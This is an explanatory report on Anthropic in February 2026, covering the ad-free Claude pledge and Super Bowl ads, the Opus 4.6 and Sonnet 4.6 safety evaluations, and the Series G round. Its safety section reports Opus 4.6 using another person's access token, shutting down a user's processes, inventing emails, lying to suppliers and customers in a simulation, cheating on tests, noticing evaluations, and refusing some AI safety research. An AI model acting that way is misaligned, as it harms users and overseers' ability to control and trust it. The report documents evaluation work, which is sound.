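# Anthropic in February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the Series G round, the Super Bowl campaign and the donation for AI regulation

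## Anthropic at the start of the month, and its Super Bowl campaign against ads in chatbots

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela Amodei, its president, and other former staff of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that is also bound to a public purpose, which Anthropic (2026) describes as securing the benefits of AI and mitigating its risks.

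Anthropic's product is Claude, the name of both a family of AI models and the chat assistant that runs on them. In February 2026 the models came in three tiers: Opus, the largest and most expensive, Sonnet in the middle, and Haiku, the smallest. Developers who build on Claude pay by the token, the unit of text that models read and write, which is often part of a word. Many use Claude as an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Anthropic attributed more than 80 percent of its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) to business contracts, according to Inc.'s *Anthropic Takes a Shot at OpenAI With Its First-Ever Super Bowl Ads*.

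On 4 February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising and launched a set of commercials about the promise. It released Claude Opus 4.6 the next day. Two of the commercials aired on television on 8 February, the day of the Super Bowl, American football's championship game. On 12 February Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round, its Series G, and a $20 million donation to a group that campaigns for AI regulation. It released Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February.

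### OpenAI's plan for ads in ChatGPT

The campaign responded to OpenAI's decision to test ads in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), dated 16 January, Fidji Simo announced that the test would start soon and cover logged-in adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. More expensive subscriptions would stay free of ads. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called ads "a last resort for us as a business model", as the business outlet Prof G Media recalled during the dispute.

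Simo argued that ads would widen access by paying for more generous use on free and low-cost plans. She set out five principles for them. Under "answer independence", ads would not influence what ChatGPT tells a user and would always be separate from the answer and clearly labelled. Under "long-term value", OpenAI promised not to optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT. The other three covered OpenAI's mission, the privacy of conversations from advertisers, and users' control over personalisation.

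In OpenAI's mock-up, a user asks about a Mexican dinner party, gets recipes, and sees an ad for hot sauce underneath. OpenAI would choose ads relevant to the current conversation. It would not show them to users it knew or predicted to be under 18, or near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics. Simo also looked forward to ads that would let users ask questions before deciding whether to buy.

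### The argument for an ad-free Claude

Anthropic gave its reasons in a post on its website, *Claude is a space to think*. The post rules out sponsored links beside a conversation, advertiser influence on Claude's answers, and product placements that the user did not ask for.

Anthropic argued that users of search engines and social media expect paid content and have learned to filter it, but that conversations with a chatbot are open-ended and people disclose more in them than they would type into a search box. This lets the chatbot help them better, but also makes them easier to influence. From an anonymised analysis of conversations with Claude, Anthropic reported that "an appreciable portion" touched on sensitive or deeply personal matters. It gave no percentage, so readers cannot tell how common these conversations are. Anthropic added that many other conversations involve software engineering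 or hard thinking, where an ad would be out of place.

Anthropic illustrated the incentive that ads create with the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers would go through possible causes, such as stress, surroundings and habits, based on what might help the user most. An assistant that depends on ads would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to make a sale. Anthropic granted that the two aims will often coincide. When they don't, the user may be unable to tell, because a recommendation inside a fluent answer lacks the visible label of a sponsored search result.

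Anthropic also had a reason specific to AI. Developers are still learning how the goals they set for a model in training translate into particular behaviour, so a commercial goal could have effects that nobody intended. This is a serious worry if the ad business influences the model's training, but much less of one if a separate system places ads under a finished answer.

OpenAI had planned this separate arrangement, and Anthropic had another objection to it. Ads in their own box would still give the company a reason to maximise engagement, meaning how long people stay and how often they return. The most useful exchange may be a short one, or one that settles the matter so the user doesn't need to come back. Anthropic has some of the same incentive, since customers who pay by the token pay more when they use more. But those customers see the bill, and Anthropic earns nothing more when someone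 on a flat monthly subscription chats for an extra hour.

Anthropic conceded that transparent or opt-in ads might avoid some of its concerns, but argued that advertising incentives "tend to expand over time" as they become part of revenue targets and product plans, blurring once-clear boundaries. It cited the history of ad-supported products without naming one. Most of the case against OpenAI depends on this forecast, because only it explains why a company should refuse a harmless ad today. The months since February allow a first check on it.

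Anthropic explained its decision in mild terms, calling it "a choice with tradeoffs" and writing that other AI companies "might reasonably reach different conclusions". It could revisit the pledge if it needed to, and promised only to be transparent about its reasons. The pledge also allows Claude to find, compare and even buy products, provided that the user, not an advertiser, starts the process. Anthropic made no explicit promise about commissions on such purchases.

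### The four commercials

The commercials were much less polite. The agency Mother made four of them under the title "A Time and a Place". Each opens with a single word across the screen. Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) lists the words as "Betrayal", "Violation", "Deception" and "Treachery". A person then seeks advice from an actor playing a chatbot, who speaks in a stilted, effusive way, and the advice turns into a sales pitch.

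Two of the four films aired with the Super Bowl. According to the trade site The Stable, they were "How do I communicate with my mom?", a 60-second spot for the half hour before kick-off, and "Can I get a six pack quickly?", a 30-second spot for the game itself. In the longer one, a man who wants to get on better with his mother hears some solid ideas and then a plug for a dating site that matches young men with older women, according to Muse by Clios' *You Won't Find Ads In Claude AI, Says Anthropic's Big Game Ad*. Waters (2026) reports in *Anthropic Criticizes OpenAI Ad Strategy in Super Bowl Campaign* that the site is fictitious and is called Golden Encounters. In the shorter one, a man doing pull-ups asks a muscular trainer for help with his abdominals. The trainer asks for a few personal details for a workout plan and then recommends height-boosting insoles, with a discount code. The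 other two films follow the same pattern.

Anthropic had never advertised at the Super Bowl before. In Fortune's *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, Goldman (2026) gave the cost only as "millions of dollars".

The films that Anthropic put online end with the words "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The version broadcast during the game was softer. According to The Verge's *Anthropic's Super Bowl ad has a change* (2026), it granted that ads have their time and place but added that "your conversations with AI should not be one of them". The Verge took this as a step back from a direct attack on OpenAI. The change may not have been a response to criticism, since campaign text on the trade site Creative Salon gives nearly the same line as the in-game spot's punchline.

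Neither version names OpenAI. Daniela Amodei insisted on Good Morning America that the ad was not about OpenAI or any company other than Anthropic, Goldman reported. That is hard to believe, because the campaign used an online slogan about ads coming to AI less than three weeks after OpenAI had announced that it would introduce them.

### The reply from OpenAI

Altman responded on 4 February, four days before the game, with a post of about 420 words on X. Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) reprints it in full. He wrote that the commercials were funny and had made him laugh, but he also called them "clearly dishonest". He said that OpenAI's most important principle for ads was that it would not do "exactly this", and that its users would reject such ads anyway. He argued that Anthropic had used a deceptive ad to criticise deceptive ads that did not exist.

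He then claimed that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than people in the United States used Claude, and so OpenAI had "a differently-shaped problem". Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", he said, while OpenAI needed to reach billions who cannot pay for a subscription. The argument has some merit. Anthropic had promised to keep investing in the smaller models behind its free version and said it might consider cheaper plans, but it had not explained how a company without ads could pay for free use on ChatGPT's scale. The line about rich people went too far, however. Newser's *Anthropic Takes Its Fight With OpenAI to the Super Bowl* (2026) cites a TechCrunch passage pointing out that Claude had a free tier. OpenAI also meant to show ads to its $8 subscribers, who do pay.

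Altman's last complaint was about control. He wrote that Anthropic blocked companies it disliked, including OpenAI, from using its coding product. He also said it wanted to write the rules for what people may do with AI, and now wanted to tell other companies what their business models could be. He warned of "one authoritarian company" and "a dark path". Kate Rouch, OpenAI's chief marketing officer, made the same charge: "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control." These complaints didn't address whether ads belong in chatbots, and Anthropic had said explicitly that other companies might choose differently. But the resentment about rule-making was real, and it came up again in the political spending of Anthropic and of OpenAI's backers.

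### Were the commercials dishonest?

Altman had the stronger argument about the films themselves. They show an assistant that slips a sales pitch into its own advice, which OpenAI had ruled out in writing 19 days earlier. Satire normally exaggerates, but a viewer who knew nothing else would have got a false idea of OpenAI's plan. Some admirers of the campaign seem to have been misled in this way. In *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes the marketing professor Scott Galloway, who explained the campaign's power by imagining a chatbot that notices a user's depression and suggests the antidepressant Lexapro, although OpenAI had excluded ads near conversations about mental health.

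Ars Technica wrote on 5 February that OpenAI had begun testing ads weeks before, but OpenAI dates the start of the test to 9 February, the day after the game. Nobody could therefore compare the films with OpenAI's actual ads when the game aired.

The written pledge is easier to defend because it also covers separate ads and explains why Anthropic would refuse those too. Altman's post doesn't answer that argument. OpenAI's January promise not to optimise for time spent comes closest to an answer. So the companies disagreed less about what ChatGPT's first ads would look like than about whether OpenAI's limits would hold once advertising brought in a lot of money.

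### Effects on Claude's use

The French bank BNP Paribas analysed chatbot traffic after the game and found that visits to Anthropic's site rose 6.5 percent and Claude's daily active users rose 11 percent, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad*. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which also advertised at the game, gained 2.7 percent and 1.4 percent. Claude also entered the top ten free apps in Apple's App Store.

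EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic's Claude 11%* attributes the whole gain in daily users to the ad, but Opus 4.6 had come out three days before the game and could have drawn users by itself. Percentages also make a small product's growth look larger. Claude's 11 percent gain would represent more people than ChatGPT's 2.7 percent only if Claude had at least about a quarter of ChatGPT's daily users, and CNBC described Claude's user base as still much smaller than ChatGPT's.

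Estimates of app downloads raise the same difficulty. Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* estimates that downloads peaked at 225,000 on 17 February, compared with about 40,000 a day, or 1.2 million a month, through most of 2025. Daily revenue from the app, after Apple's and Google's cut, doubled from $270,000 to $545,000 at its peak. Appfigures attributes the delay between the game and the peak to word of mouth and press coverage. But Anthropic also released Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, and the funding round had made headlines five days earlier. The campaign probably helped, but these figures don't show how much.

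Marketing experts judged the campaign mostly by how much attention it got. Lichtenberg quotes the columnist Mark Ritson, who called it "the first piece of effective brand strategy the AI category has produced". Galloway thought Altman had made matters worse for OpenAI, because a market leader should not dignify a smaller rival with an essay. Two experts consulted by the Wisconsin School of Business were more reserved. They agreed that the ad got noticed and set Claude apart from ChatGPT, but not that it would attract the right customers or was worth the risk to Anthropic's brand.

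### How ChatGPT's ads have developed

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) repeated the company's January principles and gave more detail on targeting. OpenAI would match ads to the topic of the current chat, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads. Free users could turn ads off if they accepted fewer free messages a day.

ChatGPT's advertising business passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, according to the marketing site PPC Land, and $1 billion by 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, The Information reported in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By then the ads reached 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

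OpenAI later loosened several limits of the January plan. By May advertisers in the United States could also reach people who had not logged in, as Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'* reported. By the end of August most campaigns bid for clicks or other outcomes, so more of OpenAI's ad income depended on what users did after seeing an ad. In October ads began to appear in places other than the bottom of the answer. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) described a format that fills the processing time between prompts, and the illustration in OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows a grocer's ad on screen while ChatGPT generates an image. That month OpenAI also explained how it chooses ads. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of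 conversation, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers.

Anthropic's forecast that ads would expand has so far come true for their reach, targeting and place on the screen. By OpenAI's account, the boundary between ads and answers that the commercials mocked has held. In August the company still described its ads as clearly labelled, separate from the answers and without influence on them, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) still limited them to the Free and Go plans. OpenAI also reported that its measures of user trust had not suffered, but it published no figures. Its promise about time spent is even harder for outsiders to check. In the August announcement, OpenAI also said it intends to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. In advertising, "native" usually means that an ad takes on the form of the content around it.

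Claude still carried no ads in late 2026. When Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no ad tier or sponsored answers in the filing, and no sign of plans for either. Anthropic's revenue came from metered use and subscriptions. The February pledge was still on its website that month, with the same wording. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that the listing and the company's large financial commitments could test the policy as advertisers take more interest in Claude's users. Rijo puts the commitments for computing power alone at $269 billion or more. If Anthropic changed the policy, the pledge would require it only to explain why.

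## Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6: what they could do and how their release was judged safe

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, each with a system card, a document in which a developer reports its tests of a model's capabilities and safety. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, with outside groups running a few, and it decided whether the results were good enough for release.

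### Features, prices and scores

Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 was the first Opus model that could handle a million tokens at once. This context window was still in beta, and prompts of more than 200,000 tokens cost extra. Adaptive thinking, another new feature, lets the model determine how much to reason before it answers. Compaction replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary, so that an agent can keep working when its context window fills up. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, users could also try out agent teams, in which several agents work on parts of a job in parallel.

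Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the same as Opus 4.5, its predecessor from November 2025. Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 and $15. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*, it also had the million-token window in beta and became the default model on the Free and Pro plans.

The scores below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6.

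| Test | Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer the rule behind a visual puzzle | 37.6% | 68.8% | 58.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks on a command line | 59.8% | 65.4% | 59.1% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a computer by mouse and keyboard | 66.3% | 72.7% | 72.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix problems in real software | 80.9% | 80.8% | 79.6% |
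| MCP-Atlas | Use outside software tools over many steps | 62.3% | 59.5% | 61.3% |
| GDPval-AA | Produce professional office work | 1416 points | 1606 points | 1633 points |

Opus 4.6 improved most on abstract puzzles and not at all on SWE-bench Verified. Its score on MCP-Atlas fell only at the maximum effort setting; one setting lower, it reached 62.7 percent, about level with Opus 4.5.

For GDPval-AA, the testing firm Artificial Analysis blindly compares pairs of models' work on the same task and converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Under the standard Elo formula, a model with a lead of *d* points is expected to win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of comparisons. Opus 4.6 led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 144 points, which gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.36)), or about 70 percent.

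Sonnet 4.6 rated 27 points above Opus 4.6 on the same test, which implies that it would win about 54 percent of comparisons between the two. It also nearly matched Opus at operating a computer, at 60 percent of the price per token. It was clearly weaker on ARC-AGI-2 and Terminal-Bench, and Anthropic still recommended Opus for the hardest reasoning.

Neither model stayed near the top for long. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Its *Claude Opus 4.6* shows that the model ranked second of 155 at its release and now ranks 37th of 240.

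### The threshold for automating AI research

Anthropic judged both models under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), voluntary rules that tie the safeguards a model must have to its dangerous capabilities. It released the models under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had first activated in May 2025. These include security against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

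The hardest judgement concerned AI R&D-4, the RSP's threshold for a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic worries that AI that can do its own research could speed up progress so much that current methods of assessing and reducing risk no longer work.

To rule this out, Anthropic had built research tasks that a model would need to pass before it could plausibly do the job. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one task, the model must speed up low-level code, and Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up would take an expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with Anthropic's standard setup and 427-fold with an experimental one. On a suite of scaled-down research projects, it scored 0.61, just above the threshold of 0.60. It fell short on a few tasks, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where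 it passed 66 percent of the complex tests but needed 90 percent.

These results don't show that Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job, which involves vaguer problems that take weeks. But Anthropic could no longer use the benchmarks to rule this out, so it relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether three months of improvements to the model's tools and setup could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

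METR, a non-profit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, later obtained the survey questions. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 of 16. The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so a researcher who put the chance at 40 percent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1 percent. METR also criticised Anthropic for following up only with people whose answers implied more risk, although it saw no sign of strong pressure on them. The survey therefore suggests that Opus 4.6 probably couldn't replace a researcher, but it doesn't show that the chance was very low.

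Staff also said the model had enough "raw power" for the work but had poor judgement about simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases. Records of its use inside the company showed that it failed at many real tasks that a junior researcher would have found straightforward. This is more direct evidence than the survey, but Anthropic published no figures for it.

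Anthropic admitted that the case was weaker than for any earlier model and that it was in a "gray zone". It also expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. For Opus 4.6, the decision made little practical difference, because crossing AI R&D-4 would have required only ASL-3 security, which the model already had, and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had promised to write such a case anyway. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the release under ASL-3 but thought that the process behind it was breaking down and would not reliably lead to the right decision for the next generation.

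### Cybersecurity, biology and the model's role in its own tests

Anthropic also concluded that its current benchmarks could no longer track progress in cybersecurity. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when it had 30 attempts at each. It succeeded at the first attempt on 66 percent of tasks in CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known weaknesses in real software. The RSP had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, so these results could not automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic added six new tools for detecting misuse and considered blocking malicious traffic in real time.

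The evidence on biological weapons was mixed. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the lower limit on all six tasks in a computational biology set. But in a trial where experts used the model to plan a difficult laboratory procedure, their plans contained an average of 6.6 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for experts who used Opus 4.5. The two groups had different amounts of time, so the trial doesn't show that the newer model was less useful. Anthropic would have treated an average below 1.8 as a warning sign, a less cautious limit than the 4.5 it had used until recently. The Opus 4.6 average was well above both. Anthropic judged that the model was below the next threshold for such weapons but wrote that this was less clear than it would like, partly because it knew little about who might attempt an attack and what help they would need.

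Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. A model with harmful goals could use such access to make itself look safer. Anthropic thought the risk was small because it had found no evidence of such goals, but that reasoning is partly circular because it relies in part on the same testing process. The company warned that staff in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

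### Behaviour in daily use and in outside tests

During trials inside Anthropic, Opus 4.6 sometimes did things nobody had authorised. One user asked it to submit a code change on GitHub, a site where developers share code, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system, found an access token that it recognised as someone else's, and used it. In another case, when one of its processes seemed to have stopped working, it shut down every process the user was running.

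Anthropic describes this behaviour as "overly agentic". Clearer instructions reduced it in coding, but not when the model operated a computer through its screen. There, it sometimes made up emails to get around an obstacle. In Anthropic's broader tests, Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.5. The incidents suggest carelessness about permission rather than a hidden plan, but an agent with access to a company's systems can do damage even without one. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at concealing unwanted actions when told to, which the company called concerning but not serious enough to change its conclusions.

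The UK government's AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether an early version would sabotage research on AI safety. It found no sabotage, but the model refused to help with such research in 26 percent of interactions, down from 60 percent for Opus 4.5. The model remarked that it might be in a test in 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with 11 percent for Opus 4.5, but it could still often recognize a test when asked. When the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.5 and 50 percent for guessing.

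This ability, known as evaluation awareness, matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, received its first version of the model on 24 January, 12 days before the release. It saw no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often said that it was being evaluated. Because of this, Apollo thought it would learn little without further experiments that would take significant time. It gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's safety.

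Andon Labs has models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,018, a record, but it also fixed prices with competitors, lied to suppliers and misled customers about refunds. It promised one customer $3.50, then considered not paying because "every dollar counts". Its instructions to do what it takes to maximise profits may explain some of this. Anthropic advised developers to be more careful with such instructions than they had been with earlier models.

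### The case against sabotage, and METR's review

Anthropic published its written case on 10 February, five days after the release. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* deals with the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example if it distorts safety research or plants weaknesses in code. It leaves out harm that people cause by deliberately misusing the model. Anthropic examined eight ways in which sabotage could happen and concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It relied on four general claims:

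1. Anthropic's current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
2. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment.
4. Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason in secret and to carry out complex long-term plans, so it would find ambitious harmful actions very difficult under Anthropic's monitoring and security.

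METR reviewed the case with access to passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and asked more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the overall conclusion. It also agreed, or mostly agreed, with the claims about training, the results of the assessment and the limits on the model's abilities. METR marked its position as "uncertain" on whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals.

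Its main reason was evaluation awareness. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios, including traps that gave the model a chance to misbehave. METR expected models to recognise many of these as artificial, and wanted Anthropic to measure how often this happened and how it changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic had argued in the system card that better tests, inspection of the model's internal workings and observation of real use compensated for this. METR replied that the assessment had missed some misbehaviour and might have missed more. In its own tests of software skills, METR had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

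METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. It did not think a survey of 16 employees would reliably catch dangerous new abilities, and believed harder tests were still possible. It recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its internal use of Claude Code, rather than about a tenth.

METR's agreement is less reassuring because it relied partly on evidence that Anthropic could not have had on 5 February. METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR was more critical in its later review of the case on automated research. It judged the risk very low but found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate" to establish this, and said it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone.

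METR's independence was also limited, because the terms of the pilot let Anthropic veto publication of either review. Anthropic did not do so, and the only change it obtained was to one minor point in the sabotage review, which METR reworded to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

### The shorter assessment of Sonnet 4.6

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment only for models that might push the frontier of capability. Sonnet 4.6 performed at or below the level of Opus 4.6 on the automated tests of dangerous capabilities, so Anthropic gave it a preliminary assessment and the same ASL-3 safeguards. Sonnet's lead in office work did not affect this comparison.

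Anthropic also wrote only a short analysis of sabotage risk for Sonnet, arguing that the model was generally less capable than Opus, had been trained by similar methods, and was subject to the same monitoring and security. This sensibly avoided repeating work, but any weakness in the sabotage analysis for Opus carried over to Sonnet, the default model for free users. Sonnet 4.6 had itself passed most of the tests Anthropic used to rule out AI R&D-4.

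### What followed

METR also estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.6, which is how long skilled people take to do the longest software tasks that the model can complete about half the time. METR called the result very uncertain but still counted its evaluations of the model among the outside evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research.

On 24 February, 19 days after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the RSP with version 3.0. The original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

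Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity", in which tests could show neither that they were safe nor that they were dangerous. The political climate had turned against regulation, which Anthropic continued to call for. And some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The first reason matches Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.6. But uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous could also be a reason for stricter commitments, and the new policy loosened some of them.

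In return, Anthropic promised more openness. It would publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though it called these public goals rather than hard commitments. It would also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more amendments by 8 July. According to Anthropic, one of these, in April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

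In its review that spring, METR warned that AI could dramatically speed up AI research without fully replacing researchers, for example if models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. A test of whether a model can replace a junior employee could miss this. METR recommended that Anthropic also report measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficient its algorithms become over time and how much it spends on the various inputs to AI research.

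## The Series G round: $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation

On 12 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in its Series G, its largest funding round up to then. Private companies usually label successive sales of new shares by letter. The announcement came a week after the release of Opus 4.6 and on the same day as Anthropic's donation for AI regulation.

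### Terms and price

GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, led the round with Coatue, an American technology investor. Anthropic named D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund, ICONIQ and MGX as co-leaders and listed about thirty other significant investors.

The $30 billion included "a portion" of the investments announced in November 2025 by Microsoft (up to $5 billion) and the chipmaker NVIDIA (up to $10 billion). Anthropic did not disclose the size of this portion, so the newly announced money could have been between $15 billion and $30 billion.

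The $380 billion valuation was post-money, meaning it included the $30 billion just invested. Investors therefore valued the company at $350 billion before the round and received about 7.9 percent of it (30/380). OpenAI raised more in March 2025, $40 billion, but at a post-money valuation of $300 billion, so investors in that round received about 13.3 percent.

Anthropic's valuation had slightly more than doubled since its Series F round in September 2025, which valued it at $183 billion. Earlier shareholders gained less than that because the company had issued new shares in the meantime. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a marketplace for private shares, shows that the main price per share rose 84 percent, from $140.97 to $259.14. It also lists about $278 million of Series G shares at $20.93 each. The same price appears in the rounds before and after, so these were probably older investments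 that converted into shares on terms fixed earlier. With these shares included, the round's investors received about 8.7 percent of the company.

### Run-rate revenue and the claims behind the price

Anthropic cited run-rate revenue of $14 billion to support the valuation. If it multiplied one month's revenue by twelve, the usual method, that month brought in about $1.17 billion. The valuation was about 27 times run-rate revenue and about 83 times Anthropic's actual 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion.

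The two multiples differ so much because Anthropic was growing fast. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, its revenue run-rate was $4 billion in July 2025 and had passed $9 billion by January 2026. A run-rate understates the coming year's revenue if growth continues but can overstate it if customers cut back. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges rather than subscriptions, so it could fall quickly.

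Anthropic also claimed that:

- run-rate revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years;
- more than 500 customers spent over $1 million a year, compared with a dozen two years earlier;
- the number of customers spending over $100,000 a year had grown sevenfold in a year;
- Claude Code had a run-rate above $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of 2026.

Claude Code therefore brought in about 18 percent of the total. Anthropic also cited an estimate that the tool wrote 4 percent of all public code changes on GitHub, and promoted Opus 4.6 as the leading model for professional office work.

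GIC (2026) repeated many of these figures in its own statement, often in the same words, so it isn't independent confirmation. The accounts Anthropic had to disclose in October, when it filed to sell shares to the public, are a better check.

### What the securities filing showed

The accounts broadly support the claim about growth. Rijo gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. Revenue thus grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025. These are full-year totals, while Anthropic's claim was about run-rate at particular moments, so growth slightly below tenfold in 2024 doesn't disprove it. Growth in the first of the three years means little, because Anthropic only started selling its products in 2023.

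The $14 billion figure also looks sound. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.731 billion, or about $1.58 billion a month. That is well above the $1.17 billion a month implied by the February run-rate, as expected if sales kept rising through March. Revenue then reached $11.555 billion in the second quarter.

The customer figures are harder to compare because they were counted differently. In February Anthropic used run-rate, so a company could qualify as a $1 million customer after spending about $83,000 in one month. The filing used revenue over the previous twelve months, a stricter test. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-market research firm Sacra, more than 11,900 customers had brought in at least $100,000 each by the end of September, and together they accounted for 74 percent of revenue. The profile divides revenue into usage and subscriptions, but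 Claude Code earns both, so the split can't confirm the tool's $2.5 billion.

The filing also disclosed weaknesses that the February announcement had not mentioned. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue that year came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies.

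Anthropic's accounts also showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but this figure is misleading. About $72.4 billion of the loss came from convertible notes and similar instruments, which give investors a claim on future shares. As Anthropic's shares rose in value, so did these claims, and accounting rules treated the increase as a loss although no cash left the company. The operating loss, which excludes this effect, was $693 million, and Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter.

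### Counting partners' sales in full

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the company records these sales gross. If a customer pays Amazon $100 for Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs. Under net accounting, it would record $80 of revenue and the same profit.

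OpenAI has generally counted only its own share of what Microsoft earns from reselling its models, so a direct comparison overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. The size of the effect depends on how much the cloud companies keep. If half of Anthropic's sales went through them and they kept 20 percent of those sales, net accounting would reduce Anthropic's revenue by 10 percent. Assuming the February run-rate also counted gross sales, it would fall from $14 billion to $12.6 billion, and the valuation multiple would rise from 27 to 30. Anthropic's growth would still be very fast, but the difference could matter for claims about which company had more revenue.

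### The fall in software shares

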